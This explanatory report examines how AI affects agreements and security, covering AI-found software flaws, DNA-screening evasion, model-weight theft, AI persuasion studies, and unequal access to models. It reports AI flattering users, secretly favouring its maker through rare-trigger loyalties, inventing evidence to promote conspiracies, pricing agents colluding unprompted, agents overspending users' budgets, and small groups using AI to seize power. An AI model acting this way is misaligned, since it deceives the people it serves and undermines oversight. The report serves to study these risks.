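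Maintainers can be much less impressed by the reports than the reviewers are. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the debate. But curl's developers have complained of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, and since October they have required reports of less serious flaws to be made in public, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

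Patching has not kept up with reports of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) noted in May that Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. By November, the share of flaws with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports are mistaken or duplicates, so the backlog overstates the danger. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, but KIberblick traced the difference to VulnCheck's use of one status label, which leaves out many released patches.

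Organisations can move faster when they repair their own code. Anthropic says customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Verifying each flaw before reporting it also helps. KIberblick, which does this in a small scanning project, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported.

A patch protects users only after they install it. Verizon, an American telecoms company, studied 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to install a patch fully had risen from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon collected these data before AI increased the number of flaws to fix.

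According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), in July 2026 Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. Outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. An organisation that installs patches without testing them may reduce its risk of being attacked but increase its risk of causing a failure itself.

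### Attackers can use the same skill

An AI system that finds a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Attackers were speeding up even before models like Mythos appeared. In 2018, they first exploited a flaw on average 63 days after its patch came out. By 2024 the average was one day before the patch, and in 2025 it was about seven days before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

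The attackers' average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so subtracting it from Verizon's 43 days does not show that the average system is exposed for 50 days. Most flaws are never exploited. Of those disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, Google's researchers saw attackers use 0.23%, or about one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

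Attackers are still exploiting more flaws than before. Google counted 141 in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and that attackers may be using AI to study patches. A patch reveals where the flaw was, because it shows which lines of code the developer changed. In one case, an AI agent built by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

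When defenders find a flaw and release a patch, they can start a race between attackers and the people installing it. Suppose users take 43 days to install the patch and attackers take 5 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. Users are then exposed for 38 days. If AI cuts only the attackers' time, to 1 day, the exposure grows to 42 days. If AI also cuts installation to 20 days, the exposure falls to 19. Users are safer in the second case, even though attackers became five times as fast and installation only about twice as fast, because attackers had only 5 days to cut and defenders had 43.

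Defenders have other advantages in the long run. Developers can scan new code before they release it, so that attackers never see the flaws. Many attacks also need several flaws in a row. If an attack has three independent steps and defenders remove 90% of the ways to carry out each one, the chance that all three still work is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Checking is also becoming cheap. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, which argues that defenders have at least a temporary advantage, reports that a Microsoft tool took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in Linux.

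Defenders' advantage is weakest for old equipment that nobody maintains. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run for twenty years on software whose maker has gone out of business. AI can find flaws in this software as easily as in any other, but nobody will write the patches. Giving defenders early access and restricting everyone else also helps only for a limited time. Anthropic expects many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos soon.

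### Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks

Biological defences have to work even against people who have not signed any agreement. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus will probably need DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare each order with a database of known threats, have a biologist review any match, and check who the customer is.

AI can help people evade the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins so that they looked unfamiliar but might still work. They generated more than 70,000 variants and ran them through the screening software, which missed many of them. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers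 didn't make the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many of the variants it missed would have been harmful.

A 3% failure rate could still matter, because someone who generates 100 variants can expect three to pass screening. Someone with a copy of the screening software can find out which three before ordering anything. Companies can make this harder by keeping the software on a central server and limiting the number of queries.

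Human failures may matter more than gaps in the screening software. In 2023 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. An average detection rate can hide suppliers that don't screen their orders. If nine out of ten companies catch 97% of dangerous orders and the tenth doesn't screen, the average is about 87%, but a buyer who knows about the tenth company can always get the DNA there.

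If screening fails, officials need to detect the outbreak quickly. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and AI can search the results, hospital records and news reports for anything unusual. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected 12 days (four doublings) earlier will have infected one-sixteenth as many people.

The evidence that AI can detect outbreaks is weaker than the evidence on screening. Many studies test systems on past outbreaks, which carries the same risk of leakage as past-casting. In a well-known live case, an automated system called HealthMap flagged the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, but rated the news as only moderately serious. A human editor at ProMED, a disease-alert service, had already begun to investigate, and published a fuller warning about half an hour later.

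A warning is only useful if somebody acts on it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A warning 12 days earlier would still leave most of that wait, so health services would need other ways to slow the disease. Forethought suggests that AI could give each person tailored advice about their exposure, which would be too much work for human contact tracers.

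### Stopping the theft of models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't get the copy back.

A high enough risk of theft would stop developers from agreeing to slow down. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 60 to each developer and a race was worth 30. Suppose that a thief who copies a restrained developer's model can overtake both developers, leaving each with 10. Suppose also that developers who race stay ahead of any thief. If the probability of theft is *t*, restraint is worth 60(1 − *t*) + 10*t* = 60 − 50*t* to each. This is less than 30 when *t* exceeds 0.6, so both would then rather race even if they trusted each other completely.

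To prevent theft of a model's weights, a developer can keep few copies, require two people to approve any access, and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The speed limit helps because the files are so large. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take under three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the slower rate is still enough for a group of 128 chips to answer text questions. A thief who controlled 100 such groups could take a different piece from each and finish in little more than a day, so the developer also has to monitor the groups together. AI can help by watching for unusual traffic and access requests.

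In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo described 38 ways to steal model weights and five levels of security against them. The highest level would stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. The team thought that developers couldn't yet reach that level and would need government help to do so. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced over 100 security controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. It did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

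A rival may be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by asking the model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using it. Data centre security doesn't prevent distillation, because the developer itself sends the answers to users who appear to be paying customers.

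Protecting weights can also make an agreement harder to verify. One of Baker and colleagues' six sources of evidence is national intelligence, which includes hacking. A data centre secure enough to keep out thieves and spies could also hide a forbidden training run. Governments that secure their data centres will therefore need another form of inspection to replace spying.

### When a defence looks like a threat

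A defence can also alarm a rival that relies on being able to strike back. Suppose country A has 100 nuclear warheads and expects 20 to survive a surprise attack by country B. The threat of those 20 deters B. If B builds a shield that stops 90% of them, only two will get through, and A may no longer believe that it can deter an attack. Even if B wants only protection, A has to plan for what B could do with the shield. To get 20 warheads past it, A would need 200 to survive, which at the same survival rate means an arsenal of 1,000.

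The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, largely to avoid an arms race. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Russia later cited American missile defence as a reason for developing new nuclear weapons.

Defending AI projects could cause the same problem. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from a reckless bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, for example with cyberattacks on data centres. If that is right, a country that makes its data centres impossible to sabotage removes one of the few restraints on its own project. Its rival may therefore attack before the defences are finished. In the earlier example of shifting power, A preferred to fight at once if its chance of winning would otherwise fall below 0.2, and the defences B is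 building can cause such a fall.

The risk that a defence will help someone start a war depends on what it protects. A vaccine against a natural disease or a patch for hospital software does little to help an attacker. Fixes to open-source software also protect both sides, because Chinese and American banks run many of the same programs. Shields against retaliation are dangerous, but rivals could agree to limit them or to build them at the same pace. Even a vaccine can look suspicious if a government stockpiles it against a disease that nobody else is worried about, because that government might plan to release the disease.

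### Defensive acceleration

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it. One attraction is that it often needs no agreement. Forethought points out that anyone can start work on a defence, while delaying a dangerous technology may require a consensus. Even a small head start could matter if the defence then arrives before the threat.

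Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related case in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He argues that people are freer and more peaceful where defending is easier than attacking, as in mountainous Switzerland. Communities that can protect themselves have less need of a powerful central authority to decide who is dangerous. His examples of such protection include secure software, better ventilation and tools that help people judge what is true.

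The hardest cases for this approach are technologies that help both attackers and defenders. Anyone who learns to find flaws in defenders' software faster also learns to find them in everyone else's. Developers can still favour defence by paying for patches as well as searches, automating the installation of patches, and giving maintainers the first look. The evidence from Glasswing suggests that funding the steps after the search would now do more good than building a better scanner.

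Defence also works poorly against a threat that needs to succeed only once. A bank can recover from a theft and repair the flaw, but a society may not recover from an engineered pandemic. Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough if very powerful AI arrives soon. In 2025 he suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause and, if that proved too weak, giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Governments could do that only by agreement, so in the worst case the strategy would lose its great advantage of not needing consensus.

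### Measuring which side is gaining

The number of flaws that AI finds is a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because it rises whichever side benefits. It is better to track each threat through to its outcome.

| Defence | Measure that can mislead | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Flaws found | Share of exploited flaws that most users had patched before the first attack |
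| DNA screening | Average detection rate | Share of disguised test orders that get past the weakest company |
| Outbreak detection | Number of alerts | Number of people infected before officials act |
| Model weights | Number of security controls | Time and money that hired testers need to copy a dummy file of the same size |
| Shields against retaliation | Share of missiles stopped | New weapons that rivals build in response |

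Public data cover software best, and there the signs for 2026 are mixed. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month up to August, compared with 10.5 a month in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The number of flaws exploited before the software's makers knew about them rose more slowly, from eight a month to 11, but reached 22 in August. These figures don't measure how much damage the attackers did, and they can't include attacks that failed because someone had already installed a patch.

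## Keeping the tools from serving manipulation and collusion

An intent-aligned AI system will help its operator deceive people if the operator wants to. Tools for reaching and keeping agreements can therefore be used for harm as well as good. For example, a tool that makes promises binding can also make threats binding.

| Function | Use in an agreement | Abuse of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
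| Eliciting priorities | Finding concessions that the parties can trade | Finding where a party is weakest and pressing there |
| Mediation | Proposing terms that both sides prefer to conflict | Steering both sides towards terms that suit the mediator's owner |
| Confidential dealing | Bargaining over secrets without revealing them | Fixing prices or plotting a coup |
| Monitoring | Checking for forbidden training runs | Watching a government's critics |

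In the earlier deal between two AI developers, A valued getting its way on the pause at 60 points and on inspections at 10. A mediator uses these numbers to find a good trade, but a manipulator could use them to choose a threat, because A will give up most to protect its position on the pause.

Steering is harder to notice. In the original bargaining example, both sides prefer a split to a fight as long as A gets between 40 and 80. A mediator that secretly favours A can propose 75 for A every time, and B will still do better to accept 25 than to fight for an expected 20. B's freedom to refuse gives it little protection, and a wider bargaining range gives the mediator more room to favour A.

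### How persuasive AI is

A biased mediator or adviser can do more harm if it is also persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people who had strong incentives to win. In three of its four experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

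| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Another eight hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 points |
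| AI systems | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would do little to help a government that had already signed a bad treaty, but a manipulator that needs its rival to keep complying for years would have to keep persuading it.

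The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt the persuader had lied (*r* = 0.05).

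Knowing more about the issue gave participants only modest protection in these experiments. The AI systems' lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Diplomats should still be harder to persuade than paid volunteers, since they know more and can consult colleagues before they answer.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, examined what makes AI persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Models instructed to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving models information about the participant increased persuasion by just 0.43 points on average.

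Findings on tailoring conflict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites Matz and colleagues, who found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. In a negotiation, though, a leaked bargaining limit is probably more dangerous than a leaked personality profile, because a rival who knows that B will accept 25 doesn't have to change B's mind about anything.

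The most persuasive methods also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, since telling a Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot that has to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones.

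*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, in election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. Rand told Scientific American that the effect was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts, even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), such imbalances can appear even when models are instructed to be truthful. Two governments whose delegates run on the same model might therefore get unequal service without anyone planning it.

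### Correcting false beliefs

AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most of them discussed it with an AI that argued against it. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic.

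The first experiment removed possible causes one at a time. The effect didn't clearly weaken when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when the conversation was presented as a debate, or when the AI wrote half as much. But it fell from 10.9 points to 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of more than half the original effect, so the other features might still matter somewhat.

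In *Just the Facts*, the AI argued only against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was well within chance.

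The same mechanism probably explains both results. People respond to a large supply of relevant claims, and they can't check those claims during a conversation. Truth has an advantage only if something limits what the AI may say. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points when promoting a theory but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against one. The increase was small partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

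A rule against false claims still allows paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An adviser that wants B to concede could list ten true signs of A's strength and omit every sign of its weakness.

Developers' choices also matter. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points even when the model was told to raise it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage from the other models, leaving participants less convinced than they had been at the start. But the researchers knew which claims were false, and a negotiator may not know that any need correcting. Corrective conversations also don't build a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025)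 reports.

### Flatterers, double agents and weapons

An AI adviser can mislead because it flatters its user, because it secretly serves its maker, or because a rival openly uses it as a weapon. Asking the adviser the same question on behalf of both sides can help distinguish these causes.

| Adviser | Tells A that A's chance is | Tells B that B's chance is | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
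| Flatters whoever is asking | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Secretly wants B to give in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Openly works for A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two chances should add up to 1, so a total above 1 reveals the flattery. This flattery is also enough to prevent a deal in the original example. A now demands at least 85 − 20 = 65, while B, which thinks A's chance is 0.35, concedes at most 35 + 20 = 55. If each adviser adds *f* to its own side's chance, their estimates of A's chance differ by 2*f*, so the bargaining range disappears when *f* exceeds 0.2.

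Flattery is common in AI systems. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that users rated the flattering answers more highly. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. The company's overreliance on users' immediate feedback had contributed to the problem. This evidence covers older models and mostly personal advice, but ministers may also prefer advisers who agree with their plans.

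A hidden loyalty is harder to detect, because a disloyal adviser can give both sides consistent answers that are biased the same way. For example, it might give sound advice on inspections but always recommend its maker's data centres for a joint project. Testers could look for errors that favour the maker, or compare the advice with that of other companies' systems. As with an AI inspector, a loyalty that appears only after a rare trigger could escape these tests.

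The maker of an AI system might not need to hide anything to influence a dispute. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides use the same few systems, power could pass to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

Testing models for political slant is a start. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that compared models' answers to the same request made from opposing political viewpoints. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as even-handed on 97% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic wasn't a neutral judge, since it designed the test and used a Claude model as the grader. Earlier that year, Sean Westwood and colleagues had asked more than 10,000 Americans to assess answers from 24 models, and the respondents saw most of the models as leaning left. Both results can be right, because a model can give both sides equal help and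 still seem slanted to readers. But both studies tested American politics, and a model could do well on them and still favour its maker's government in a treaty negotiation.

An AI that openly works for the other side is the easiest of the three to recognise, but B may still find it persuasive. To guard against this, the parties could agree on a maximum length for messages and a minimum time between them. Limits like these removed the AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters. They would also slow the negotiations and leave out some useful information, so governments might apply them only to arguments and let their delegates exchange draft terms freely.

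### Deals at other people's expense

Honest tools can also do harm by helping users make deals that hurt others. Suppose two AI companies each earn 30 when they compete on price and 45 when they secretly agree to charge more, which costs their customers 50. The deal is worth 15 to each company, so a good mediator would find it, but it leaves society 20 worse off. The earlier result about efficient outcomes also leaves out this harm, because it counts only the parties to the agreement.

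A cartel has the same problems as two rival states. Its members hide their costs, suspect one another of cheating, and can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. Sealed hardware and self-enforcing contracts could help with all three problems. Companies with lawful contracts need these tools less because they can already go to court.

Ordinary software can already raise this concern. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its software for recommending rents used competing landlords' confidential data to keep rents high. RealPage settled in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to limit its use of recent private data. Software may also keep prices high without companies planning a cartel. In a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues, pricing agents that ran on language models arrived at high prices without instructions to collude.

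People planning a coup also need secrecy and trust. Suppose a plot needs ten people, each with a 10% chance of informing on the others. The chance that nobody informs is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If AI systems can do the work of eight of them, that chance rises to 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 81%. Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, warns that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage in taking over.

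### Do good and bad effects feed on themselves?

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that AI could make public understanding either much better or much worse than it has ever been. AI could make claims easier to check and forecasts easier to get. It could also confuse people unintentionally, by producing plausible errors faster than anyone can correct them. And governments or companies could use it for propaganda and surveillance.

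The article's main argument is that early effects reinforce themselves. People with good reasoning tools find it easier to recognise and choose better ones, while people with bad tools find it harder to see what is wrong. Developers also train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early AI systems also shape what users expect, which affects what companies can sell.

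Suppose that every improvement in public understanding leads to another that is *k* times as large. An initial gain of 10 then grows to 10/(1 − *k*), which is 20 if *k* is 0.5 and 100 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else stops them. Losses grow in the same way. Forethought argues that *k* could be high because AI lets propagandists work with fewer willing helpers and gives people less time to adapt to new methods of deception. Forethought's evidence is mostly historical, such as the Scientific Revolution for gains and cults that isolate their members for losses, and it gives no estimate of *k*.

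The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect a lower *k* for falsehoods. The effects of a single conversation mostly faded within months, and corrections worked. People were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the experiment with the four newer models, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation. After an AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI had instructions to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than nine points with Claude, Gemini and Grok. It fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions. But the posts were hypothetical, and the experiments didn't test the effect of getting most of one's news from one AI system for years.

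### Can coordination tools favour defenders?

In its design sketches, Forethought accepts that coordination tools could help companies collude and small groups plot coups. It still wants people to build the ones it calls "defence-favoured". It argues that the benefits are very large, that the world may need such tools to get through the development of advanced AI safely, and that somebody will build them anyway, perhaps with less care.

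Some tools seem to favour defenders because they work in the open. One example is a facilitator that interviews hundreds of people and publishes a summary of where they agree. Another is an AI system that compares a public body's internal records with its public statements and reports any contradictions. Forethought also proposes "charter tech", which would search constitutions, treaties and company rules for loopholes. If everyone has it, the public can close loopholes that a few people with sole access could otherwise exploit first.

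Critics can reply that confidential tools help small groups most. A government negotiating a treaty already has diplomats and lawyers, and it will eventually have to explain the treaty to a legislature. Plotters have no such support and don't want to explain their plans to anyone, so a private, reliable mediator may be far more useful to them.

Forethought points out that small cliques can already recognise and act on their common interests relatively easily, while large groups struggle. A group of five has only ten pairs who might need to talk, but a group of 1,000 has 499,500, so a tool that makes discussion easier helps the larger group more. This is a good argument for open facilitation, but it doesn't resolve the worry about secret dealing, because the main obstacle for a small conspiracy is trust rather than the effort of discussion. Forethought considers it an open question whether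 the benefits outweigh the harms.

The critics' argument is strongest against general-purpose tools that let anyone make any deal in secret. But governments can't give up secrecy altogether, because an AI inspector has to read confidential records. They could keep the records secret but publish who is using the tool, what users may ask and which answers it can give.

### Checks for buyers and regulators

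A buyer should know who trained the tool, who pays for it, and whose instructions it follows. Disclosing this to the people who talk to the tool is not enough to protect them. In *Just the Facts*, participants who knew that the AI would try to persuade them still changed their minds by 9.1 points, not clearly different from the original 10.9. Disclosure is more useful before anyone starts using the tool, when a government can still reject a mediator from a company with a stake in the result.

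The buyer can then run the test with opposing users on many invented disputes. Because a maker might train its system to recognise a standard test, the buyer should include old cases from its own files, with the names changed. Old cases with known outcomes can also reveal answers that are consistent but wrong.

An auditor should check what the tool leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. The auditor could ask a second system to use the same documents to make the best case for the opposite recommendation. If that case relies on important facts that the tool omitted, the tool may have been using true statements to mislead. The auditor also needs to see the tool's instructions and a sample of its real conversations. The sample should be random, because a maker that can choose it can hide the worst conversations.

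Regulators can also limit which subjects secret dealings may cover. For example, they might allow two AI companies to ask a sealed inspector whether either has exceeded a training cap, but not what prices the other plans to charge. Publishing every change to the list of permitted questions would make it harder to repurpose a chip-monitoring system to surveil dissidents.

The provider could also keep encrypted logs that investigators can open with a court's approval. Spies would want these logs, as would a government looking for its critics, so the provider could split the key among a court, a regulator and an independent body. These rules would bind only providers that obey the law. Conspirators could run an open model on their own computers, and even a small model may be persuasive enough. Hackenburg and colleagues took a Llama model that can run on a laptop and used a second model to pick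 the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

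## Who has the tools and who does not

Even a tool that deceives nobody can favour whoever has the better version. Four gaps in access matter for reaching and keeping agreements.

| Gap | Tool it distorts most | How |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor users | AI delegates | The side with the better delegate tends to get better terms |
| Insiders with unreleased models and everyone else | Defences | Insiders can find and fix flaws months before others can |
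| Companies and the governments that oversee them | Monitoring | Officials depend on a company to explain its own models |
| Leading and other states | Shared forecasters, mediators and inspectors | The weaker state has to trust its rival's system or use an older one |

### A better agent against a worse one

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 of its staff. Claude first interviewed each person about what they would sell or buy and at what price. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled in a chat channel without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

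On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

In the version where people really exchanged their goods, they made 186 deals, or about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At the average price differences, someone who made that many deals through Haiku instead of Opus would lose 2.7 × $2.68 + 2.7 × $2.45, or about $13.85, which is nearly 14% of the budget. The other side gains what one side loses to a worse price, but both sides lose when an agent misses a deal.

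The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345). A larger study might find that people notice a little, but they see only the deal they got, and any price within the bargaining range is better than no deal.

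Telling agents to bargain aggressively didn't significantly improve prices or sales either. Instructions made a large difference in the negotiation competition described earlier, but every delegate there ran on the same model. Anthropic calls its experiment a pilot. The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they had little reason to fight over the price.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received about 7% to 14% less, than when the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. In the worst case, with GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average payment fell from $1,423,090 to $1,221,980.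 If the goods had cost the seller $1 million, its profit would have fallen by nearly half.

Weak agents also broke their users' limits. The small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its user's budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. A government whose agent made these mistakes could end up with a treaty worse than no treaty. Most of these models were already far behind the best in 2025, so the figures don't measure the gaps between today's agents.

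In other experiments, size and price were imperfect guides to how well a model bargained. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply chains, a more capable buyer didn't necessarily get more for its user, because capable models tended towards balanced deals. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models haggle over a house from strong and weak positions. GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, often captured all the available gain as the seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even from a strong position. A party that can't afford the leading model could test several cheaper ones on old disputes before choosing one to negotiate for it.

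### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

Some AI capabilities are not available to everyone who can pay for them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore planned to limit the model's use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days. The general version refuses many cybersecurity requests.

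OpenAI had good reason to be careful, but the restriction favours the testers. They can use the full model to search their own software for flaws, while a hospital outside the group has to wait for someone else's patch. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's staff have a longer head start than the testers, since they worked with Astra for weeks before the release. A developer could use an unreleased model to prepare for talks with a regulator or a rival, and nobody outside the company would know how good the model's advice was.

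Governments can also cut off access. On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

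The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Mythos returned more slowly, starting with a group of American organisations that the government approved on 26 June, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. OpenAI said the same day that it was restricting a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A foreign ministry that relied on Fable as its delegate would have lost it for more than two weeks, perhaps in the middle of a negotiation.

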